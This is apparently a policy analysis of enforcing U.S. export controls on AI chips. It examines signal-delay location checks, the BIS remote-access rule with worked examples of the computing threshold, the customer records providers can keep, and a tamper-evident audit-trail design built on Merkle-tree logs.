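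Chip designers could put the function that signs the timed replies in ordinary software, firmware or dedicated hardware. According to R Street Institute, CSET judged ordinary software to be the cheapest and least secure option. Dedicated hardware would be the most secure but wouldn't help with chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise because designers can update it on existing chips and it is harder for users to change than ordinary software. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that he didn't expect the update to be much work for Nvidia.

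The scheme relies on the protected part of the chip that holds its keys. R Street Institute, citing the CSET study, notes that some export-controlled chips lack this part, so the scheme won't work on them. It also can't protect servers that smugglers take from a warehouse before anyone installs them.

Chips from designers who don't cooperate are a larger gap. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Huawei designs its own AI chips and has no reason to make them report to an American landmark.

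CSET concludes that location checks would improve enforcement but that their "significant shortcomings" limit their net value and have received too little attention. Its conclusion is more cautious than the 2024 study's, though its researchers still recommend the method.

### What a late or missing reply means

A fast reply is strong evidence because physics rules out the alternatives. A late or missing reply has many possible explanations:

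| What the landmark sees | What it establishes | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A fast signed reply near the approved site | The key is within the calculated distance | The chip is there, or someone has extracted its key |
| A fast signed reply near another site | The key is not at the approved site | An unauthorized move, an approved move missing from the records, or a faulty landmark |
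| A reply much later than usual | Very little about the location | Congestion, a damaged cable, a relay or a move |
| No reply | Nothing about the location | An outage, an isolated network, maintenance, storage, a refusal or diversion |

The second row would be the most useful to investigators, but smugglers can avoid it. If a chip in Hainan answered a landmark in Hong Kong within 6 milliseconds, it would have to be within 600 kilometers of Hong Kong. A smuggler can prevent such a fast answer by delaying the reply or blocking the landmark. Careful smugglers will therefore mostly produce late replies or none, and the system will detect them because they can't prove that their chips are in the right place.

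IAPS suggests investigating when a chip's response time changes suddenly, for example when a chip in Singapore that has responded in 3 milliseconds for months starts taking 25. It notes that changes in a data center's connections can have the same effect. The auditor can start by checking the other chips in the building. The network is the most likely cause if they all slowed down on the same afternoon, but if only the eight chips in one server did, the auditor should ask to see that server.

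Counting every chip that fails to reply as diverted can overstate diversion. Suppose 500 of 100,000 exported chips are in China and never reply. Of the remaining chips, 1 percent don't reply for a whole month because they are in storage, under repair or cut off from the network. That adds 995 chips to the 500 diverted ones, so about one in three of the chips that don't reply is in China.

If a chip doesn't respond to the check, the chance that it is in China rises from one in 200 to about one in three. But if BIS treated every silent chip as a violation, it would be wrong about two thirds of them.

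Some sites will never respond to location checks because their servers have no connection to the internet. A bank or government agency may use such an "air-gapped" network to protect its data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says these sites could use periodic on-site audits instead. This exception is reasonable, but smugglers might also claim to need it, so BIS would have to approve isolated sites in advance and inspect them more often.

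Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, in which machines regularly confirm that their neighbors are still present. These checks show that the machines are together, so a smuggler would have to move the entire group to evade them, but they don't show where the group is. At an isolated site, an inspector who found some of the machines in place could be more confident that the rest were there too.

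### Is location worth knowing?

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers within complex, often opaque systems, and that interpreting the data would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation.

The technical part of this argument has weakened. A public measurement network placed a rented B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed site, and the estimated costs are small compared with the value of the chips. Daily or even weekly replies would be enough to show that a server hadn't been moved to China, so a delay check doesn't need to track chips in real time. The administrative part is more persuasive. BIS has few officers to investigate leads, and a list of 1,495 unresponsive chips is of little use if nobody can visit them.

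Tech Policy Press makes the stronger point that a chip's location doesn't show who uses or controls it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and the timing would be the same in both cases. This is a serious limitation now that BIS also regulates remote access, and improving the landmarks won't remove it.

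The check can still be useful. If the Super Micro servers were in China, as prosecutors allege, neither a replica in a warehouse nor a relay could have returned a signed reply in time.

### Back doors and kill switches

The most heated objections concern security. Nvidia's slogan in 2025 was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. If every advanced American chip had either one, a criminal or hostile government that learned to use it could attack hospitals, banks and laboratories around the world. Customers might also buy from other countries to avoid the risk.

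China has raised the same fear. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met with Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denies this, but even a false accusation can hurt sales, and an American law on location checks would make the accusation more believable.

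Supporters reply that timing a signal requires neither a back door nor a kill switch. The chip signs a random number and sends it back, which gives the landmark no access to the customer's data or control over the chip. According to Transformer, the method also doesn't reveal a chip's exact location. IAPS presents it as a way for owners to prove a claim about where their chips are, since an owner can always decline to answer.

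The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

The fear of a later demand for a kill switch has some basis. Among the possible uses of location checks, IAPS listed "region locking," which would disable or slow down a chip whose location a regulator couldn't verify. Such a kill switch would make the innocent causes of a missing reply much more dangerous, because a damaged undersea cable could shut down a compliant data center. If a missing reply led only to a phone call, the same cable fault would barely affect the operator.

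The R Street Institute objects even to a system without a kill switch. Cloud customers rely on the chip's protected area to keep their data secret from the data center's owner. Dalton argues that giving this area a new communication path would create a weakness in the part of the chip that is supposed to be safest. Attackers could also flood the landmarks with traffic or manipulate the delays, and smugglers could put chips in places where the location estimate is ambiguous.

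New firmware carries a risk, since any added code can contain mistakes. But the protected area already answers outside challenges whenever a chip performs attestation, and the server's ordinary network connection carries the messages. A timed challenge could use nearly the same exchange. Dalton's claim that the change would defeat the protected area's purpose therefore seems too strong, unless designers give the chip a much broader connection than the check needs. An independent review of the firmware would help settle the question. An attack on the landmarks would mostly cause missing replies, so the damage would again depend on what BIS did about them.

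Privacy depends partly on where the landmarks are. A circle 400 kilometers wide reveals little about a company, but a landmark in the next building could reveal a chip's location very precisely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more private method for future chips with stronger physical protection. The chip would contact the landmark without identifying itself, measure the delay and work out its own location. It would then sign a statement that it was in a permitted area, without revealing which one. The verifier would have to trust the chip's own calculation, so the method would work only if tampering with the chip were very difficult.

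### Could location checks allow more exports?

Supporters also argue that these checks could help the chip industry. If the government can't tell whether chips stay in Malaysia, it may restrict sales to everyone in Malaysia. IAPS suggested in 2024 that better tracking could reduce the need for such broad bans and license requirements. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes giving companies more access to allied and neutral markets if they adopt security measures, which would encourage them to compete on security. The proposal excludes access to China and Russia.

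This has a precedent, at least on paper. According to rebuilding.tech, a BIS program approved certain foreign data center operators in advance if they could verify that their chips had stayed in the intended country, and the program named signal delay as one possible method. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which has since been rescinded. The November 2026 rule offers companies no general way to avoid its new license requirements by proving where their chips are.

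Nvidia has moved closer to the supporters. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Fleet Intelligence would help detect and prevent smuggling. He said no company could stop smuggling alone and called for industry and government to work together.

An operator such as a neocloud has little reason to repair a broken connection to a landmark quickly if it gains nothing from the check. If regular replies meant faster approval of its next order, it would lose money whenever a chip failed to reply.

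## Records of who rents the chips

A location check can confirm that a server is in the building named on its license, but not who is using it. If a Shenzhen company rents the server over the internet, it can train AI models on chips that it would need a license to buy. Since November 19, 2026, a new section of the EAR, 15 CFR 744.24, has required a license when a foreign data center provides enough computing power to such customers. Compliance depends on who the customers are and how many chips they use, so most of the evidence has to come from the cloud company's business records.

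### How section 744.24 works

Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they can't download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. The new rule narrows that position rather than overturning it by declaring that renting out a chip is an export.

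The license requirement applies to the chips. A company needs a license to export or reexport covered chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies worldwide, so it can cover a shipment to Tokyo that would otherwise need no license. BIS reviews applications case by case.

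A data center can also come under the rule long after its chips arrive. If a Tokyo data center opens with only Japanese customers and a year later signs a contract with a large Beijing company, BIS treats the change in end use as an in-country transfer, even though the servers don't move. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export, such as one that bought the servers secondhand.

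The usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content doesn't apply to servers that contain covered American chips. A covered chip inside a server built in Taiwan is still subject to export controls, however small its share of the server's value.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. For services that already existed, the 90-day deadline is February 17, 2027, and an operator that continues without a license after that may "face future export restrictions". The operator must have obtained the license by that date, not just applied for it, so its business partly depends on how quickly BIS processes applications.

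### Counting to 12 million

Computing power becomes "significant" when it exceeds an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. Nvidia's published speeds for two of its data center chips, without sparsity, give these numbers:

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 8 bits | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

At eight chips per server, 758 H100s fill 95 servers, which draw roughly a megawatt. That is about a tenth of the threshold in earlier guidance. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that in May 2025 BIS told companies to look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more.

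The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, a provider might have linked sites in Tokyo and Osaka with the following customers:

| Customer | Site | Chips rented | Headquarters of customer or ultimate parent | TPP counted |
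|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company in Frankfurt | Tokyo | 300 H100s | Shenzhen | 4,749,600 |
| Robotics company in Beijing | Osaka | 150 B200s | Beijing | 5,400,000 |
| Hotel group in Macau | Osaka | 60 B200s | Macau | 2,160,000 |
| Bank whose Shanghai staff use the chips | Tokyo | 400 H100s | New York | 0 |
| Online retailer, for product recommendations | Osaka | 200 B200s | Hangzhou | 0 |

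The restricted customers account for about 4.7 million in Tokyo and 7.6 million in Osaka. Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but together they reach 12,309,600, so the provider needs a license. It could get back under the threshold by taking nine B200s from one restricted customer. It could also separate the two sites so that they no longer work as one system, though it would then need network diagrams and software settings to prove it.

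The calculation assumes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the computing power of all restricted customers. The preamble to the rule is unclear about this, since it refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If each customer had its own threshold, nobody in the table would come close to it. Compliance would also cost much less, because a provider could mostly ignore customers that rent a single server. If the threshold is shared, 42 restricted customers with one eight-chip B200 server each would exceed it. Until BIS clarifies the rule, the cautious choice is to add all restricted customers' computing power together.

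TPP also measures speed, so whether a customer crosses the threshold depends on how many chips it can use at once, not on how much computing it does in total. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, but one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets more than 300 times as many chip-hours. A provider therefore needs the start and end time of every rental, since a monthly average could hide a day when a customer exceeded the threshold.

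A customer could stay under the threshold by splitting its rentals among providers. If a Shenzhen company rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, it has 2,100 chips, but each provider has a record of only 700. Only someone who compared all three customer lists would notice. The split would make it inconvenient to train a single large model, because connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data center, but the chips would work well for running many copies of a finished model.

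### The provider's records

Five kinds of record can help a provider show that it complied:

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Customer file | The customer's identity, headquarters and ultimate parent | The customer may be a front, or someone may have bought it since the last check |
| Contract | The capacity promised, the permitted uses and any ban on resale | The customer may break it |
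| Allocation record | Which chips each account had, and when | The provider writes it and can change it |
| Access log | When and from which network addresses people signed in | Users can hide their addresses, and an address doesn't show where a company has its headquarters |
| Bills and payments | How many chip-hours the customer bought and who paid | A third party may pay, or one bill may cover several users |

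The rule requires much less than this list. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, but its summary names only one check, for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. Companies must decide for themselves which contracts, logs and bills would make their diligence robust. The EAR's record-keeping rules may require them to keep those documents for five years if they relate to a regulated transaction.

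The ownership check goes further than the license requirement. If a Beijing investor holds 20 percent of a Japanese startup, the startup's headquarters and ultimate parent may both still be in Japan, in which case its computing power wouldn't count toward the threshold. The provider is still supposed to find out about the investor and should record why it concluded that the startup was outside the restricted group.

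BIS's May 2025 guidance helps clarify what diligence might involve. Morgan Lewis lists some of its red flags, including a customer that won't disclose where its ultimate parent is headquartered and a company renting out computing power that can't affirm that its users aren't headquartered in China. The law firm also warns against relying on boilerplate clauses and signed self-certifications. In July 2025, an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty in the first BIS settlement based on what an exporter had "reason to know".

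A signed form from the customer is only a starting point. Suppose a five-person startup in Singapore signs a statement that it has no Chinese parent or users, then rents 400 B200s. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, its bill would be about $860,000 a month. The provider should ask where the money comes from and what the startup is doing with the chips. If the payments arrive from an unrelated company in Hong Kong, the form is very weak evidence that the startup has no Chinese parent or users.

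Access logs need more careful reading because sign-in locations don't reliably show which chips count toward the threshold. The New York bank in the example has staff signing in from Shanghai, which doesn't count, while all 300 of the Frankfurt software company's chips count even though its staff sign in from Germany. A provider that only blocked Chinese network addresses would turn away the bank's Shanghai staff and miss the software company.

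### What machines can attest

Chips can supply better evidence for the allocation record. At the start of a rental, the provider's system could send each chip a challenge containing a fresh random number, the account number and the time. The chip would sign the challenge with its own key, as it does in ordinary attestation, and the exchange would repeat every hour until the rental ended. The Beijing robotics company's rental would produce signed receipts from 150 different chips. An auditor could multiply the number of chips by their TPP and add the result to the totals for other restricted customers.

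These receipts would prove that 150 genuine chips were working at the time, but not that the robotics company was using them, because the provider supplies the account number. If the provider entered a Japanese customer's number instead, the chips would still sign the receipts.

The customer could also sign each receipt, so that the provider couldn't move chip-hours to another account without that customer's key. The provider's allocation software could run on a machine that attests to its own code, making it harder to change the software unnoticed. Neither measure would stop a provider and a customer from falsifying the records together.

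An auditor could also compare the chip-hours a provider sold with the chip-hours it had available. A provider with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours to sell each day. If its receipts cover only 20,000, the other 4,000 could be idle time, maintenance or a customer missing from the records. Power readings would help distinguish these, since a chip training a model draws far more power than an idle one.

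The provider doesn't need to read the customer's data for any of this, because its bills already show how many chip-hours the customer bought. The recommender exemption is harder to check because it depends on what the customer used the chips for. The Hangzhou retailer could use the same 200 B200s to recommend products for part of the day and train a language model for the rest.

In confidential-computing mode, the hardware can attest to which program a customer loaded while keeping the customer's data secret. This would be good evidence if the program could only recommend products. But most developers use general-purpose software that can train a recommendation model or another kind, so a hash of that software wouldn't show which kind the customer trained.

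Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct check in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights of the model they were training. An inspector could later get the developer's account of the training run, repeat small parts of it and check whether the results matched the hashes. This could distinguish a recommender system from a language model, but Shavit's paper describes a design rather than a working product. The developer would also have to let a person or a trusted machine examine its training data.

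Receipts can't establish who ultimately owns the account holder or whether it resells access. The five-person startup could rent its 400 B200s to a company in Shenzhen through its own website, and the Tokyo provider would have perfect receipts for the startup's account but no record of that company. BIS also covers "indirect" access, so a provider should require resellers to identify their customers and keep the same records, though the resellers' customer lists would also need checking.

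### BIS's reasons

Restrictions on selling chips to Chinese-headquartered companies already applied wherever those companies were located. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the control on remote access a "logical extension" of these restrictions. It argues that a restricted company could use rented chips to train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

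This argument is persuasive, since a model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns, but the threshold still allows a lot of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s. A customer with 757 such chips, one below the limit, could match that total in about five months. Developers of the largest models use far more computing power than this, so the rule is more likely to slow them down than to stop smaller companies from training useful models.

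### Industry's objections

The most predictable complaint is cost, because a cloud company may gain and lose customers every day and now has to trace the ownership of many of them. Morgan Lewis wrote before the rule came out that data centers are neither police nor financial institutions, and that many of their judgments about risk will inevitably be wrong. The firm recommends a written procedure for deciding when the facts add up to a "high probability" of a violation. A provider that followed one could show that it had treated similar customers alike, even if some of its decisions were wrong.

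The checks also require information that customers may want to keep confidential, such as their investors, their users or the purpose of a large computing job. Chinese law may prevent some customers in China from accepting a contract that says American export controls apply to them. Morgan Lewis suggests a more neutral clause in which each party promises to share accurate information that the other needs to comply with its own laws. The firm concedes that this makes the contract less certain. A customer that can't share its ownership records still couldn't satisfy the clause.

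Host governments also have an interest. Two Singaporean ministries said they were consulting companies about the effect on business, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). They also said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls.

The legal dispute with the highest stakes may be over past deployments. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about their legal status "contestable". Operators that rented chips to Chinese companies before November 2026 could cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing. But in May 2025 BIS warned foreign data centers that training AI models for Chinese customers could support military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction. Those uses were already subject to a license requirement, which depended on what the operator knew about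 the customer's purpose. The old opinions are therefore a good defense for operators with ordinary commercial customers, but a weaker one for operators that ignored signs of military work.

If BIS treated an earlier deployment as a violation, the consequences could spread beyond the operator. The EAR also prohibits financing, storing, using or servicing an item despite a known violation, so banks that lent money against the servers and engineers who repaired them might have to ask whether they could continue. Records of what the operator knew, and when, would be very important in such a case, but a company that thought the rules didn't cover rentals had little reason to keep such records.

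These questions may be harder to resolve because of who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, had ordered and written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the think tank CFR: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Companies will still have to take their questions to BIS. Morrison Foerster suggests that they use the comment period to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

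### A basis in statute

The rule relies on BIS's power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so it has to treat a change of tenant as a transfer of the chips even when they stay in the same building. An operator might challenge that. Renting a server in Texas to a Shenzhen company also appears to fall outside section 744.24, because a server that never leaves Texas is neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country.

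The Remote Access Security Act would address both problems by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover remote access (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Foreign entities would need a BIS license to reach controlled items through a cloud network or similar system, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). BIS could then regulate the access itself, whether or not the chips moved or their use changed.

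The House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate referred it to its banking committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists it as still in committee. Since December 2025, the committee has also had a Senate version from David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican (S. 3519, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*).

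Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, and Gottheimer said it would give American companies "legal clarity". It could help a provider that has noticed the startup's payments from Hong Kong but worries that reporting them would break a promise of confidentiality. Because reporting would be voluntary, a provider could still choose not to look into the payments and so have nothing to report.

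## Joining licensing records and chip logs in one audit trail

A license for the Singapore company's 800 chips doesn't normally identify them individually, and an attestation identifies a chip only by its device key. An auditor checking whether the 800 chips now sending attestations are the 800 that BIS licensed has to get records from the chip designer, the server maker and the exporter, then match them by hand.

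A joint audit trail would match licensing records with chip logs once, before shipment, and then keep a history of each chip that nobody could change without detection. No government or company appears to run a complete one, and BIS has published no standard for building it. The design below combines existing parts, such as device keys, export declarations and the tamper-evident logs that web browsers rely on, but nobody has tested them together.

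### Registries and pilots

Most earlier proposals are for a chip registry, a database that lists each chip and its current owner. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) credits Fist and Grunewald with a 2023 proposal for an export-control registry that would require a report whenever someone acquired, transferred or retired a chip. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, written before the 2024 election, predicted that a registry would reduce smuggling but said that BIS probably lacked the money to enforce it and that Congress was unlikely to pass it soon.

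Later proposals differ on who should report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have chip producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assigns reporting to chip owners and data center operators, and estimates that a registry could be ready in less than a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would start tracking chips at the factory and keep each chip's ownership history and declared use in a tamper-resistant database. All three are designed for international agreements on AI, so they assume more cooperation between governments than BIS can count on.

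Avellar's proposal is closer to what BIS does now. BIS would keep a registry of serial numbers and owners and run an online platform where software compares exporters' customer reports with licenses, shipping records and serial counts. A person would review the mismatches. She expects trouble with reexports, because some foreign companies and governments may not report them.

Congress has considered giving BIS the necessary power. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of covered chip products, listing each one's location and current end user. Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the products would have to supply this information on request. The amendment is a version of the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved unanimously in March 2026.

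The closest existing practice may be at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) says KAUST based its controls on the conditions of its BIS export license, partly by expanding the work of a research review committee dating from 2009. The consultancy's general design for such sites includes an inventory by serial number, custody records from purchase to decommissioning, and an outside monitor that checks compliance continuously.

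Alvarez & Marsal discloses that it is the outside consultant at KAUST. It therefore has a stake in recommending the role. It also admits that KAUST had advantages most operators won't have, including individually negotiated license conditions and support from the head of state.

The Abu Dhabi company G42 has announced a similar plan. When The National (2026) reported it in February, G42 already had approval to buy advanced Nvidia chips. G42 promised a "Common Operating Picture" that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It also intends to track computing use cryptographically. By July, the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal described G42 as operating under this framework, but members of the consultancy's team had helped design the underlying controls.

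Fleet Intelligence covers another part of the problem, but only for machines that operators choose to enroll. NVIDIA says the cloud companies Lambda and IREN tried it before its general release.

### From license to device key

The missing link is a shipping list with one row per chip. For the Texas company's sale to Singapore, the list would have 800 rows, each with these fields:

| Field | What it identifies | Who has the information |
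|---|---|---|
| License number | The permission to export | Exporter |
| Approved site | The building where the license allows the chip | Exporter |
| Server serial number | One of the 100 machines | Server maker |
| Chip serial number | One of the eight chips in that machine | Server maker |
| Key fingerprint | A hash of the chip's public key | Chip designer |

No single company necessarily has all five, so the match is hard to make later. It should be easiest for the server maker, which switches machines on to test them before shipping. During the test, it could send each chip a fresh challenge and take the key from the signed answer. The list would then record the keys of chips that answered from inside those servers, and a typing error in the designer's files wouldn't affect it.

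The exporter would sign the whole list and put its hash in the export file. The buyer would check the list on delivery and add its own signature. If a sale to an American-owned buyer needs no license, the row could cite the exporter's report to BIS instead.

Some chips would have incomplete rows in the audit trail. For Hopper chips outside confidential-computing mode, an auditor would have only serial numbers and would have to rely on inspections.

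Resellers are a bigger difficulty. Avellar describes a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, that sell to small resellers scattered around the world. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every sale along this chain is an opportunity for smuggling. Avellar concludes that tracing every chip's papers isn't feasible and proposes tracing a random sample instead.

Her objection is strongest against an auditor who tries to collect the papers afterwards. If both sides sign each transfer when it happens, nobody has to reconstruct it, but a reseller can still refuse to sign. One solution is to keep a chip on the last holder's account until a new holder accepts it. The last holder would have to explain why the chip had stopped responding, giving it a reason to insist on a signed transfer. A seller's liability for later resales generally depends on knowledge, so a contract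 or license condition would have to impose this duty.

### What to record

After the shipping list ties a key to a license, later records need only cite the key. Eleven kinds of event would cover most chips from the factory to the scrapyard:

| Event | Who signs | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Which chip it is |
| Sale | Seller and buyer | Who holds it |
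| Export | Exporter | How many chips left, and for whom |
| Receipt | Carrier and recipient | How many arrived, where, and who took them |
| Enrollment | Chip and data center operator | Which chip it is, and who claims to run it |
| Periodic attestation | Chip and verifier | Which chip it is, how many work, and whether this stays true |
| Location check | Chip and landmark operator | Roughly where it is, and whether this stays true |
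| Move | Both sites and the carrier | Where it is |
| Repair | Data center and repair shop | Why it is silent, and which chip replaced it |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | Who holds it now |
| Destruction | Recycler and a witness | Why the count fell |

Many of these records carry two signatures, which give the most protection when the signers have conflicting interests. A buyer that has paid for 800 chips won't normally sign for 792, and a repair shop has little reason to accept responsibility for a chip it never received. The protection disappears if the signers work together. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that employees of the seller conspired with the buyer. If so, they could have signed false records that were consistent with each other.

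When a manufacturer replaces a failed chip, the server keeps its serial number but attests with a different key. The repair entry must retire the old key and link the new one to the same license. Otherwise the auditor sees one missing chip and one unauthorized chip in its place.

None of the eleven events shows who uses a chip. To show this, a cloud company would have to add its rental receipts, which have weaknesses. It should also record any new contract that takes its restricted customers over the Bureau of Industry and Security's computing threshold.

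When an entry is wrong, such as one that lists the wrong building, the company should add a correction that cites the original entry and keep both in the record. An auditor can then see what the company originally believed and when it learned of the error, which is useful when liability depends on what the company knew.

### How the log works

These records must be stored where nobody can remove or alter them unnoticed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chip governance should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, because preventing all tampering isn't realistic.

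The simplest method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the sixth. Correcting the sixth changes its hash too, so every later entry must also be changed. An auditor who kept yesterday's last hash can therefore detect a change to any entry made up to that point.

But checking a single entry this way can mean reading thousands or millions of others. A Merkle tree avoids that. In a log with eight entries, A to H, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH. It hashes those in pairs to get ABCD and EFGH, then hashes these two together to get the root, a single hash that changes if any entry changes.

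The company running the log signs a checkpoint at regular intervals, such as every hour, containing the root, the number of entries and the time. An outsider can then use two short proofs to check the log against its checkpoints.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. To prove that entry C is in the log, the log operator supplies the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH. If the result equals the signed root, C is in the log. The auditor needs only three hashes and never sees the other seven entries.

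A consistency proof shows that nobody has removed or changed anything since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the log had only A to D on Monday, so Monday's root was ABCD. On Tuesday it has all eight entries. The operator supplies EFGH, and the auditor combines it with Monday's root. If the result is Tuesday's root, Monday's four entries are still there, unaltered and in the same order. With less convenient numbers of entries, the proof needs a few more hashes.

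These proofs stay small as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. If 100,000 chips report every day for five years, they produce

100,000 × 1,826 = 182.6 million entries

That is between 2²⁷ (about 134 million) and 2²⁸ (about 268 million), so an inclusion proof needs at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The log would receive slightly more than one entry per second. If an entry with its signatures takes five kilobytes, the full five years would take roughly 900 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The other ten kinds of event are much rarer and would add little.

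The checkpoints also make it hard to backdate a document. If a data center produces a repair ticket dated March 3, but the ticket first appears in the log on June 10, after the auditor asked about the chip, the March date is at best unconfirmed.

### Two working models

Certificate Transparency has used this kind of log at a much larger scale for more than a decade. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created false ones for Google and others. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for these certificates. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, and major browsers reject certificates without signed evidence of logging.

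Certificate logging works on the web because browsers reject unlogged certificates, and a website that uses one loses visitors. An AI chip computes just as well whether or not it is logged, so logging would have to be enforced another way. For example, BIS could refuse the next license, or the chip designer could refuse repairs and software updates. The pressure would be weaker than on the web, because a smuggler can do without a license and perhaps without repairs.

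The other model comes from the IETF. Its working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) designed a general system for signed statements about products, mostly with software in mind. A supplier signs a statement and sends it to a log service, which checks it against published rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, so anyone who has the statement and the receipt can check both without contacting the service.

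This would suit the shipping list well. The Texas company could send the list and its receipt with the crates, and the Singapore company could check both on arrival. The log service could also reject some entries automatically, such as a resale where the seller wasn't the chip's current holder, or where the buyer's country required a license and the entry cited none.

A chip registry could be built on top of such a log. The registry would show who has each chip today, and an auditor could check it by replaying every event in the log. BIS could run the log itself, but its software is so limited that its case system can't send reminders to staff. For location checks, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The same reasoning applies here, because a chip designer that ran the log would be keeping records on its own customers.

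### Reconciling one data center

Suppose a data center has bought 512 eight-chip servers under one license. The auditor compares the log's record of what should be there with the chips that have answered in the past three days:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped to the site | 4,096 |
| Returned to the manufacturer, with papers | 12 |
| Expected on site | 4,084 |
| Reporting | 4,070 |
| Silent | 14 |
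| Silent, but explained by repair tickets | 9 |
| Left to investigate | 5 |

The totals are only a summary. The comparison itself has to go key by key:

1. List every key that arrived at the site. Cross off each one with a signed record of return, resale, departure or destruction. The remaining keys are the expected ones.
2. List every key that has correctly signed a fresh challenge in the past three days.
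3. If a key is on the second list but not the first, investigate how the chip got there.
4. If a key is on both lists, look at its latest location check. Investigate if the result is incompatible with the approved site.
5. If an expected key is silent, look for a repair or storage record that entered the log before the audit began. If there is one, accept it for now and set a date to check again.
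6. Investigate every silent key that has no such record.

Comparing totals alone would miss a swap. If someone removed five licensed chips and installed five smuggled ones of the same model, the number of chips reporting would stay the same, but the key-by-key comparison would show five missing chips and five unexpected ones.

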